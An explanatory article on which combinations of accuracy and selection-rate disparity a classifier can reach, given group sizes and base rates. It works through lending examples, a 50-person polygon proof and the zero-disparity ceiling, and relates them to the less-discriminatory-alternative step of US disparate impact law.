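# Which combinations of accuracy and selection-rate disparity a classifier can reach, given group sizes and base rates

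## Base rates, selection rates and the less discriminatory alternative

A lender that uses a classifier to approve or reject loan applicants can describe the results with two numbers. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, where a correct decision approves an applicant who would repay or rejects one who would not. Disparity is the gap between the approval rates of two groups, such as men and women. The size of each group and the share of its members who would repay limit which pairs of accuracy and disparity are possible. These limits matter in discrimination law, where a court may have to decide whether a lender could have had a smaller gap without making worse loans.

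Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 2. Each has a true outcome, positive if the person would repay and negative if the person would default. A real lender learns these outcomes late, and usually only for the people who got a loan, but the definitions are simpler if we assume that every outcome is known.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
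| Would repay | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| Would default | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 300 | 90 | 390 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The base rate (BR) of a group is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, here 60% in group 1 and 35% in group 2. The selection rate (SR) is the share that the lender approves, here 360 of 600 (60%) in group 1 and 120 of 400 (30%) in group 2. Changing the lender's rule can change the selection rates but not the base rates of these applicants. Both rates are 60% in group 1, even though the lender rejects 60 people who would repay and approves 60 who would default.

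Disparity (Δ) is the selection rate of group 1 minus that of group 2, where group 1 is always the group with the higher base rate. This lender's disparity is 30 percentage points. (The "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice compares the two rates by their ratio instead.)

The lender treats 390 repayers and 410 defaulters correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which lenders seldom do, since a default can cost far more than the interest forgone on a good loan. It is therefore useful to separate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of all repayers whom the lender approves, from the false positive rate (FPR), the share of all defaulters whom it approves. They are 78% and 18% here. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, combine them into a utility:

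U = TPR − λ · FPR

λ is the weight the lender gives to approving someone who defaults. With λ = 1 the lender's utility is 0.60, and with λ = 2 it falls to 0.42. A perfect rule has utility 1 for any λ. If λ equals the number of defaulters divided by the number of repayers, which is 1 in this example, utility ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy.

A perfectly accurate classifier approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. Its disparity is therefore BR₁ − BR₂, which is 25 points for these applicants.

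At the other extreme, a lender that approves everybody has no disparity and an accuracy of 50%. The feasible region is the set of all pairs of disparity and accuracy (or utility) that some classifier reaches on the population. The zero-disparity ceiling is the highest accuracy or utility available with equal selection rates. A classifier is on the frontier if any improvement on one measure would make the other worse. Some of the mathematics also allows randomised classifiers, which may approve a person with a probability of, say, 0.7 instead of giving a plain yes or no.

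### The three steps of a disparate impact case

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision-maker discriminates on purpose or explicitly considers a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral has unequal effects without sufficient justification. Laufer and colleagues set out the disparate impact case in three steps. A rejected loan applicant first shows a disparity, such as approval rates of 60% for one group and 30% for another. The lender can then claim business necessity, arguing that its model predicts default reasonably well and that avoiding default is a legitimate aim. The applicant can rebut this by proposing a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another decision rule that serves the lender's purpose as well and has lower disparity.

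Such an alternative exists, in theory, for the lender above. The lender could approve 36 fewer applicants from group 1 and 36 more from group 2, with 20 repayers and 16 defaulters in each set. The total numbers of approved repayers and defaulters would not change, so the overall true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy would stay the same. The selection rates would become 54% and 39%, halving the disparity to 15 points.

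An alternative of this kind can win a case, and it is also evidence that the lender could have avoided the harm. A court can order the lender to adopt it, and the risk of losing a similar case gives other lenders a reason to look for alternatives before they are sued.

When base rates differ between groups, a perfectly accurate classifier must select the groups at different rates. Defendants can argue from this that accuracy forces the disparity, and that bringing selection rates closer together must reduce accuracy. That does not follow for a lender with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap, which is larger than the gap a perfect classifier would have. But the argument has some merit, because Laufer and colleagues prove that no classifier with equal selection rates can exceed a certain utility that depends on group sizes and base rates.

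### Federal and state law as of December 2026

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and in housing in 2015. It has never decided whether they are available in credit.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which sets a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It requires every agency to give low priority to enforcing this liability. The order's main argument is that fear of liability all but requires businesses to consider race.

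The most direct change for lenders is *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect 90 days later. The Bureau now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute on discrimination in lending, does not authorise disparate impact claims, because its text does not mention effects. Since 1977 the regulation had indicated that the Act does authorise them, based on congressional committee reports. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the change on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

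The Justice Department announced in June 2026 that it considers the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and the person suing must identify an equally effective approach that would produce less unequal outcomes. This makes business necessity much easier to establish, so a case would depend largely on whether such an alternative exists. The opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment statute, or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

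Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its test for housing cases, which would leave courts to work out the standard without agency regulations, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

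In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published as *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They represent California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They maintain that protection against unjustified disparate impact remains enforceable under state and federal law, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The guidance restates existing law and adds no obligations. State rules could still face a federal challenge, because the 2025 order also directs the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them.

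### Many models with the same accuracy

In any forum, someone has to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative is likely to exist. The usual reason to expect one is model multiplicity, which means that many models for the same prediction problem often have about the same accuracy but make different decisions about individuals and groups. Even changing the random seed used in training can produce such differences. A lender that trains a model once and deploys it has therefore picked one of these models more or less by accident.

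Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparity "almost always" exists, though developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They would therefore require companies that build or use predictive models in housing, employment and credit to search for such models. A company defending its model in court would have to show that it had made a reasonable search before using the model.

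The claim is plausible given the lender's figures. At 80% accuracy the lender makes 200 mistakes, rejecting 110 people who would repay and approving 90 who would default. Another classifier could make the same number of mistakes about different people, so there is a lot of room to change who is approved without changing accuracy.

The claim cannot hold without limit. A model that is 99% accurate on 1,000 applicants makes only ten mistakes. The disparity shrinks most if all ten are approvals of defaulters in group 2, and even then it falls only from 25 points to 22.5. Whether "almost always" is right therefore depends on how accurate the starting model is. Black and colleagues accept that there are technical limits to how far error can be redistributed, but, as Laufer and colleagues observe, they do not specify where those limits begin. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas took up that question. Much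 of the earlier literature had assumed an inevitable trade-off between accuracy and disparity rather than multiplicity, so both positions needed testing.

### Four questions about an alternative

Laufer and colleagues warn that their existence results do not mean better models are always available or easy to find. The question "Is there a less discriminatory alternative?" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

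1. Does a better classifier exist? Anyone who knows every applicant's true outcome can answer this by counting, as with the 36 approvals above. The answer concerns one fixed population.

2. Can a lender build it from features? A lender sees income, debts and payment history, and has to guess the outcome. Two applicants with identical features must get the same decision, or the same chance of approval, even if one would repay and the other would not. Much also depends on whether the rule may use group membership. A group-aware rule may, and could simply set a different cut-off for each group, but that comes close to disparate treatment. The CFPB gives this as one of its reasons for rejecting disparate impact in credit: creditors might start to consider prohibited characteristics in order to limit their liability. A group-blind rule has only the other features to work with.

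3. Can anyone compute it? If applicants fall into just 40 distinct combinations of features, there are already more than a trillion ways to approve some combinations and reject the rest. A good rule may be among them and still take too long to find.

4. Will it hold for new people? A rule can do well on the applicants in a dataset because it fits their peculiarities, and then do worse on the next thousand. For this reason Laufer and colleagues do not define an LDA by its measured results. They ask whether one can reasonably project that the candidate will be at least as accurate as the original model and have significantly lower disparity.

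## Proof with known outcomes: every reachable pair of accuracy and disparity

Counting can show whether a better classifier exists, and the method is easiest to follow in a small population. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) use a population of 50 people in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an earlier version of their paper on the subject.

| | Positive | Negative | Total | Base rate |
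|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 42.9% |
| Group 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Both groups | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |

The four counts for the two groups (15, 20, 5 and 10) determine which pairs of disparity and accuracy a classifier can reach. Plotted with disparity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, these pairs form a polygon with eight corners.

### A classifier that knows the outcomes

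The proof gives the classifier every applicant's true outcome, which no lender has, and lets it use group membership freely. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, calls this kind of fictional classifier an oracle and uses it as a benchmark for real ones.

Laufer and colleagues choose the assumption because it is generous to the firm. A real model uses only features, so it has fewer options than the oracle. The oracle could approve any set of people that a real model approves, so if the oracle cannot reach a pair on these 50 people, no model can, whatever its data or training method.

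A pair within the oracle's reach may still be beyond every real model. Kamiran and Calders (2011, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*) derived much the same limits more than a decade earlier and called them "top-lines", meaning targets that a classifier can approach but not beat. They did not propose using the optimal rules, because those rules rely heavily on group membership and they wanted a classifier that ignores it when deciding.

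### Accuracy and disparity from four numbers

Any classifier can be described, for this purpose, by the share of each cell that it selects:

- a, the share of group 1's positives
- b, the share of group 1's negatives
- c, the share of group 2's positives
- d, the share of group 2's negatives

Each is a number between 0 and 1. In these terms, disparity and accuracy are:

Δ = (15a + 20b)/35 − (5c + 10d)/15

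Accuracy = [15a + 20(1 − b) + 5c + 10(1 − d)]/50

Dividing out gives a simpler form:

Δ = 0.429a + 0.571b − 0.333c − 0.667d

Accuracy = 0.6 + 0.3a − 0.4b + 0.1c − 0.2d

Suppose a model selects 12 of the 15 positives and 5 of the 20 negatives in group 1, and 3 of the 5 positives and 2 of the 10 negatives in group 2. Then a = 0.8, b = 0.25, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, which gives a disparity of 0.152 and an accuracy of 0.76.

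Both formulas are linear, so raising a by 0.1 adds 0.043 to disparity and 0.03 to accuracy, whatever the other three shares are. The four shares can vary independently because, as Kamiran and Calders point out, each possible choice of the four counts is matched by some classifier.

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, derive the same structure from the eight counts of correct and incorrect selections and rejections in the two groups. Group sizes and numbers of positives fix the sums of four pairs of these counts, which leaves four counts free. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar show that many definitions of group fairness are linear in the counts. Predictive parity, which requires the share of selected people who are true positives to be the same in both groups, is an exception because it involves products of counts. The argument below therefore does not directly apply to it.

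Kim and colleagues also use the counts to compute a best-case frontier that assumes nothing about the model. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) criticises that frontier as uninformative on Adult, a US census income dataset, because no model attains it in practice. The same caution applies to the polygon, whose assumptions are equally generous.

### Why the region is a polygon

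The possible values of a, b, c and d form a four-dimensional cube. The two formulas flatten this cube onto the disparity-accuracy plane, as sunlight flattens an ordinary cube into a shadow on a wall. The resulting shape has straight sides and no dents.

We can also show directly that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If we toss a fair coin for each person to decide which of two classifiers to follow, the expected disparity and accuracy are halfway between those of the two classifiers. A biased coin can give any other point on the segment between them.

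*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar theorem for the error rate and the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The reachable pairs again form a convex polygon with a deterministic rule at every corner. The theorem also covers classifiers that see only features and cannot tell for certain who is positive, so the region is a polygon even without known outcomes.

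The polygon for the 50 people looks the same after a half-turn about the point with disparity 0 and accuracy 0.5, because reversing every decision a classifier makes gives another classifier. The reversal turns a selection rate of 30% into 70%, so the difference between the two groups' rates changes sign. It also swaps correct decisions and mistakes. A classifier at (0.152, 0.76) therefore has a counterpart at (−0.152, 0.24).

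Changing one person's decision moves accuracy by 1/50 and disparity by 1/35 if the person is in group 1 or 1/15 if the person is in group 2. Dividing the change in accuracy by the change in disparity gives 35/50 = 0.7 for group 1 and 15/50 = 0.3 for group 2, which are the groups' shares of the population. Along each edge, decisions change in only one of the four cells, so every edge has a slope of ±0.7 or ±0.3. Each cell contributes two parallel edges, which makes eight.

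### The eight corners

At each corner the classifier selects all of a cell or none of it. Clockwise from the top, the corners are:

| Disparity | Accuracy | Whom the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 1 | All positives |
| 0.429 | 0.9 | Group 1's positives only |
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2 |
| 0.571 | 0.2 | Group 1's negatives only |
| −0.095 | 0 | All negatives |
| −0.429 | 0.1 | Everyone except group 1's positives |
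| −1 | 0.5 | Everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1 |
| −0.571 | 0.8 | Everyone except group 1's negatives |

The perfect classifier is at the top. To the right of it, the rule rejects group 2's positives, and rejecting all five lowers accuracy by 0.1 and raises disparity by 1/3. The rule then selects group 1's 20 negatives one by one, until group membership alone decides every case and disparity reaches 1. Accuracy there is 0.5 because the 15 positives in group 1 and the 10 negatives in group 2 happen to make up half of this population. For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the same rule would be 62% accurate.

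The rule then rejects group 1's positives and selects group 2's negatives, which brings it to the bottom corner, where every decision is wrong. Reversing every decision along the right side of the polygon gives the left side.

A plaintiff would be most interested in the edge that runs left from the perfect classifier. Along this edge, the rule selects more and more of group 2's negatives, and each one lowers accuracy by 0.02 and disparity by 0.067. The edge crosses zero disparity at an accuracy of 0.971, the zero-disparity ceiling for this population.

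Zero disparity is easy to get if accuracy does not matter. Selecting nobody gives an accuracy of 0.6, selecting everybody gives 0.4, and a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance falls in between. Žliobaitė warns that low disparity can therefore mislead people who compare classifiers. A lender can move the cut-off on an unchanged score until almost everyone passes, which shrinks the disparity without making the scoring fairer.

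The model with an accuracy of 0.76 is well inside the polygon. Other classifiers with the same accuracy have disparities from −0.629 to 0.629, because they make their 12 mistakes about different people. This is the most extreme form of model multiplicity, because the oracle can place the mistakes wherever they change disparity most. At an accuracy of 0.98, there is only one mistake, so disparity can range only from 0.029 to 0.162.

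### Utility in place of accuracy

In their own figure, Laufer and colleagues plot utility (TPR − λ · FPR) on the vertical axis. With 20 positives and 30 negatives in the population, the formula is:

U = 0.75a + 0.25c − λ(0.667b + 0.333d)

This utility is linear as well, so the region is still a convex polygon. Each classifier's disparity stays the same, so its point moves only up or down. The perfect classifier has a utility of 1 and the classifier that is always wrong has a utility of −λ, so the centre of the half-turn is at a utility of (1 − λ)/2.

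The slopes now depend on outcomes as well as groups. Misclassifying a positive lowers utility by 1/20, and misclassifying a negative lowers it by λ/30. With λ = 1, the edges for group 1 have slopes of 1.75 (positives) and −1.17 (negatives), and those for group 2 have slopes of −0.75 (positives) and 0.5 (negatives). In general, the steepness is the group's size divided by the total number of positives for a positive edge, and λ times the group's size divided by the total number of negatives for a negative edge.

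At λ = 1.5, U = 2.5 × accuracy − 1.5, so utility and accuracy rank these classifiers alike, and the utility polygon is the accuracy polygon stretched and shifted vertically. The same eight rules stay at the corners for any λ between about 0.64 and 3.5. Above 3.5, selecting a defaulter lowers utility so much that rejecting people in group 1 who would repay reduces disparity with the smallest loss of utility.

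The choice of measure also changes how the trivial rules compare. Selecting nobody is more accurate than selecting everybody, 0.6 to 0.4, because most of these 50 people are negatives, but both rules have a utility of 0 when λ = 1.

### Randomised and deterministic rules

To reach every point in the polygon, classifiers must be able to select any fraction of a cell. A deterministic rule can select one or two of group 2's ten negatives, but not a number in between. This population has 2⁵⁰ deterministic rules, but they produce only 16 × 21 × 6 × 11 = 22,176 combinations of counts. These combinations form a grid of points inside the polygon, and some produce the same point.

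The gaps in the grid matter most near the highest accuracies. If the rule is perfect except that it accepts one group 2 negative, the selection rates are 15 of 35 in group 1 and 6 of 15 in group 2, so disparity is 0.029 and accuracy is 0.98. Accepting a second group 2 negative moves disparity past zero to −0.038 and lowers accuracy to 0.96.

To make the selection rates exactly equal, the rule must accept one group 2 negative and reject one group 1 positive. The rates are then 6 of 15 and 14 of 35, both 40%, and accuracy is 0.96. Kamiran and Calders calculate the number of such paired changes needed for equality by multiplying the starting disparity by both group sizes and dividing by the total population. Here the result is exactly one pair. When the result is not a whole number, they round up and accept a slightly negative disparity.

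Among these 50 people, the two groups' selection rates can match at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% because the group sizes, 35 and 15, are both divisible by 5. If group 2 had 16 members, the only deterministic rules with exactly equal rates would be to select everybody or nobody. A disparity near zero would still be easy to reach, and a less discriminatory alternative only needs a significantly lower disparity. The grid also becomes finer as the population grows. Among the lender's 1,000 applicants, one decision changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and disparity by at most 0.25 percentage points.

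A randomised rule can, on average, equalise the selection rates at the accuracy ceiling of 0.971. It accepts one group 2 negative for certain and a second with probability 3/7. Each run gives one of the two deterministic outcomes above, with a disparity of either 0.029 or −0.038, so the rates are never exactly equal in any single run. Laufer and colleagues allow randomised rules for ease of exposition and say that their results should also hold for deterministic ones. With 50 people, that is only approximately right, as the difference between 0.971 and 0.96 shows.

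Randomising makes a much larger difference when many people have the same features. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size. Everyone in group 1 has the same features, and three quarters of the group are positive. Half of group 2 also have these features, and half of those people are positive. The other half of group 2 have different features and are all negative.

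A deterministic rule must select all of group 1 or none of it. To keep selection rates equal, it must do the same with group 2, and either choice misclassifies half the population. A randomised rule can select each member of group 1 with probability 1/2 and, in group 2, select exactly the people who share group 1's features. Both selection rates are then 50%, and the expected error falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

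Without a limit on disparity, randomising cannot improve accuracy, because accuracy is always highest at a corner of the polygon, or along an edge including its two corners, and the corners are deterministic rules.

Lenders still have good reasons to avoid lotteries. As Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge, the same person could apply twice and get different answers. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that randomising discards information the decision-maker already has, and that the people it affects are picked by chance, whether or not their cases are uncertain. The paper criticises randomising to equalise error rates, but both objections apply equally when the aim is to equalise selection rates.

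Making a randomised rule deterministic may have little effect in practice. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes a method that first produces a randomised rule, then makes it deterministic by always taking the most probable decision. This can lower accuracy or slightly breach the fairness limit, but with the settings used in practice the randomised rule is already nearly deterministic.

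## Proof with known outcomes: how group sizes and base rates set the limit

For the 50 people, the top edge of the polygon crosses zero disparity at an accuracy of 0.971. Laufer and colleagues prove a general formula for this crossing, which they state in terms of utility. Write n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of positives and negatives in the whole population. The zero-disparity ceiling is then:

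U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] · (BR₁ − BR₂)

A firm can equalise selection rates without losing utility if and only if its classifier's utility is U* or less. The theorem allows randomised classifiers.

### Four kinds of mistake

The proof starts from the perfect classifier, which has a utility of 1 and a disparity of BR₁ − BR₂. Every other classifier makes some combination of four kinds of mistake. The last two columns give the effect of a single mistake among the 50 people when λ = 1.

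| Mistake | Utility | Disparity | Utility (50 people) | Disparity (50 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a group 1 positive | −1/n₊ | −1/n₁ | −0.050 | −0.029 |
| Reject a group 2 positive | −1/n₊ | +1/n₂ | −0.050 | +0.067 |
| Accept a group 1 negative | −λ/n₋ | +1/n₁ | −0.033 | +0.029 |
| Accept a group 2 negative | −λ/n₋ | −1/n₂ | −0.033 | −0.067 |

Rejecting group 2 positives and accepting group 1 negatives both lower utility and widen the gap, so a firm that wants less disparity has no use for either. That leaves rejecting group 1 positives and accepting group 2 negatives. Dividing the utility lost by the disparity removed gives the price of each, which is the slope of the matching edge of the polygon:

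- Rejecting group 1 positives costs n₁/n₊ per unit of disparity, which is 35/20 = 1.75 here.
- Accepting group 2 negatives costs λn₂/n₋ per unit of disparity, which is 15/30 = 0.5 here.

(The paper's appendix misprints the utility lost by accepting a group 2 negative as λ/n₊, but the price it derives is correct.)

In this population, accepting group 2 negatives reduces the selection-rate disparity with less loss of accuracy because group 2 is small, so each decision changes its selection rate a lot. Negatives also outnumber positives, so one wrong acceptance raises the false positive rate by less than one wrong rejection lowers the true positive rate.

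For each kind of mistake, the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed stays constant as the mistakes accumulate, so the best plan is to make only the kind that loses less until the selection rates are equal. There are always enough people for this. Rejecting every group 1 positive would lower group 1's selection rate to 0, and accepting every group 2 negative would raise group 2's to 1, so either way the rates must meet. Closing the whole gap of BR₁ − BR₂ with the kind of mistake that loses less accuracy gives U*.

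It remains to check that no other mixture of mistakes does better. Suppose a classifier rejects r₁ positives in group 1 and r₂ in group 2, and accepts s₁ negatives in group 1 and s₂ in group 2. Then:

BR₁ − BR₂ − Δ = r₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ − s₁/n₁ − r₂/n₂

1 − U = (r₁ + r₂)/n₊ + λ(s₁ + s₂)/n₋

Setting r₂ and s₁ to zero can only increase the disparity removed and reduce the utility lost. What is left of the lost utility is r₁/n₁ at a price of n₁/n₊ plus s₂/n₂ at a price of λn₂/n₋. If m is the lower of the two prices, it follows that:

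1 − U ≥ m · (BR₁ − BR₂ − Δ)

This holds for every classifier, including randomised ones if we use expected counts. Setting Δ = 0 gives U ≤ U*, which completes the proof.

### The ceiling for the 50 people and for the lender

With λ = 1, the utility ceiling for the 50 people is 1 − 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.952. The randomised rule that reaches the accuracy ceiling also reaches this one, and it accepts 1.43 of group 2's negatives on average. Equalising the selection rates by rejecting group 1's positives instead would require 3.33 rejections on average and lower utility to 0.833.

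A higher λ increases the penalty for wrong acceptances and lowers the ceiling, to 0.905 at λ = 2 and 0.833 at λ = 3.5. Above 3.5, rejecting group 1 positives loses less utility than wrong acceptances would, and the ceiling stays at 0.833 because these rejections involve no wrong acceptances. In this population, equal selection rates never require losing more than a sixth of the perfect classifier's utility.

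For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the base-rate gap is 25 points, and the two ways of closing it reduce utility by 1.2 and 0.8λ per unit of gap. The utility ceiling with equal approval rates is 0.80 at λ = 1 and 0.70 at λ = 2. The lender's own utility is 0.60 and 0.42, well below the ceiling in both cases, so in theory a rule could equalize approval rates and achieve higher utility.

Few people would want to adopt the rules that reach these ceilings. At λ = 1, the best rule with equal selection rates lends to 100 people in group 2 who will default. At λ = 2, the best such rule refuses 150 people in group 1 who would repay. These rules are useful for finding the limit, but a lender below the ceiling has many other ways to reduce its disparity.

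The choice of λ also matters to applicants, because a default may hurt them more than it hurts the lender. In the 2024 version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that an alternative can reduce disparity and serve the firm equally well, yet leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. For instance, the lender could approve 40 more repayers and 40 more defaulters, all from group 2, the group the change is meant to help. Disparity would fall from 30 points to 10, and the lender's utility at λ = 1 would stay at 0.60. But if a default hurts an applicant twice as much as a good loan helps, applicants' utility should be measured at λ = 2, where it falls from 0.42 to 0.34.

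Laufer and colleagues suggest requiring an alternative to be good enough under both weights. Utility is linear in λ, so an alternative at least as good as the original at λ = 1 and λ = 2 is also at least as good at every value in between. This helps when nobody knows exactly how much a default harms an applicant.

### The ceiling in terms of accuracy

For accuracy, the price of removing disparity is simply the group's share of the population, as the slopes of the polygon's edges showed. The cheaper mistakes are therefore always in the smaller group, and the highest accuracy with equal selection rates is:

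A* = 1 − (smaller group's share) · (BR₁ − BR₂)

For the 50 people, this is 1 − 0.3 × 0.095 = 0.971, as before. For the lender, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90, ten percentage points above the lender's actual accuracy.

Kamiran and Calders proved this version in 2011, and Žliobaitė credits the idea to a 2010 paper they wrote with Mykola Pechenizkiy. Laufer and colleagues extend the result to firms that weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Kamiran and Calders state that accuracy falls in a straight line as disparity falls, but they don't say where the line ends. It continues past zero disparity until the smaller group has no one left to misclassify in the direction that lowers disparity. Among the 50 people, that happens at a disparity of −0.571, and accuracy falls faster from there.

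Žliobaitė explains that the best rule misclassifies people only in the smaller group. If that group has the lower base rate, the rule accepts some of its negatives. If it has the higher base rate, the rule rejects some of its positives.

The accuracy ceiling depends on the difference between the base rates but not on their level. With two equal groups, it is 0.95 for base rates of 15% and 5% and for base rates of 55% and 45%. The utility ceiling also depends on their level, because the numbers of positives and negatives affect how much each error lowers utility. At λ = 1, it is 0.944 in the first population and 0.90 in the second.

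### When the limit binds

The table gives the accuracy ceiling for several group sizes and base-rate gaps.

| Smaller group's share | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.3 | Gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The limit binds when a classifier's error rate is lower than the smaller group's share multiplied by the gap in base rates. With a 10% minority and a gap of 0.1, it binds only if the classifier is wrong about fewer than 1 person in 100. With equal groups and a gap of 0.3, it binds on any classifier with an error rate below 15%.

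Laufer and colleagues describe the bound as vacuous except at extremely high and often unreasonable levels of accuracy, and they doubt that it would give a firm a sound defence in realistic settings. This is fair for most of the table, but not for the bottom right corner. If two groups are the same size and have base rates of 70% and 20%, a model that is 80% accurate is above the ceiling, so a firm using it could correctly argue that no equally accurate rule has equal selection rates.

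High accuracy is also a poor guide when positives are rare, because a rule that selects nobody may be right about almost everyone. Suppose a clinic wants to select people with a rare illness for treatment. Group 1 is 20% of the population and 6% of its members are ill, compared with 0.2% in group 2. Selecting nobody is 98.64% accurate, and the ceiling is 98.84%. A model needs to be only slightly better than useless, by this measure, for the limit to bind. (When group 1 is the smaller group, the difference between these two figures is always exactly group 2's base rate.)

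Measuring performance by utility changes the result. At λ = 1, selecting nobody has a utility of 0 in this population and the ceiling is 0.953, so the clinic has plenty of room to equalise selection rates. This is because λ = 1 weights missing one of the few ill people about 73 times as heavily as treating one healthy person. Whether the limit binds can therefore depend on how a court or firm measures performance.

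### The lowest disparity above the ceiling

A firm above the ceiling may still have more disparity than it needs. Rearranging the inequality from the proof gives the lowest disparity that any classifier with utility U can have, when U is above U*:

Δ = (BR₁ − BR₂) − (1 − U)/min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋]

The formula for accuracy has the accuracy in place of U and the smaller group's share in place of the minimum. A lender with our 1,000 applicants and 95% accuracy could not equalize approval rates without losing accuracy, but it could reduce the gap to 0.25 − 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. Half of a 25-point gap would therefore be avoidable. In the example with base rates of 70% and 20%, the model with 80% accuracy could reduce its disparity to 10 points.

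Laufer and colleagues ask above what accuracy a classifier can no longer have a disparity as low as 10%. The formula gives this threshold for any population. For the lender it is 94%, since 0.25 − 0.06/0.4 = 0.10.

The formula printed in the theorem is different, and it cannot be right. The 2024 preprint and the later one both give the lowest disparity as:

Δ(h′) = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] · (Δ(h*) − Δ(h⁰))

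Here h⁰ is the firm's classifier, h* is the perfect classifier and h′ is the alternative with the lowest disparity. If the firm's classifier is the perfect one, the difference in the last bracket is zero and the formula gives a disparity of 1. Among the 50 people, the perfect classifier has a disparity of 0.095, and no other classifier matches its utility, so the correct answer is 0.095. A disparity of 1 would require selecting everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

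The right-hand side is actually the highest utility available at a disparity of Δ(h⁰). The equation for the top edge of the polygon gives utility in terms of disparity, but it seems to have been written with disparity on the left by mistake. The error does not affect U*, and the appendix proof correctly describes the lowest-disparity classifier as the point on that edge with the same utility as the firm's classifier.

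### Classifiers with no lower-disparity alternative

It is now possible to say exactly which classifiers cannot be improved on a fixed population, if an alternative must have at least the same utility and a smaller gap in either direction. There are two kinds:

- classifiers whose disparity is already zero, however poor their decisions
- classifiers on the straight segment between the perfect classifier and the zero-disparity ceiling.

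Every other classifier has an alternative with lower disparity. If its utility is at or below U*, one such alternative is the classifier at the ceiling. If its utility is above U*, the classifier on the segment with the same utility has lower disparity.

For the 50 people at λ = 1, the short segment runs from a disparity of 0.095 and a utility of 1 to a disparity of 0 and a utility of 0.952. A classifier on it accepts every positive, no group 1 negatives and, on average, at most 1.43 group 2 negatives. Of the 2⁵⁰ deterministic rules, only 11 have unequal selection rates and no deterministic alternative with lower disparity. One is the perfect rule, and each of the other ten also accepts a single group 2 negative.

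In practice a few more classifiers would be safe from challenge, because an LDA must have a significantly lower disparity and a classifier close to the segment can improve only slightly. But a firm whose classifier makes many mistakes, or makes them about the wrong people, cannot use this theorem to show that its disparity was unavoidable. It would have to argue that no one could build the better classifier from the features it has, even though that classifier exists when the outcomes are known.

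### A bound on the two groups' error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) derive the same limit in a different way in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They studied neural networks designed to remove information about group membership from the data before making a prediction, but their bound applies to any classifier. If the selection rates of two groups are equal, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

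If a classifier selects 45 people from a group of 100 in which 60 are positive, it must reject at least 15 positives, so its error rate in that group is at least 15%. In general, a group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its base rate and its selection rate.

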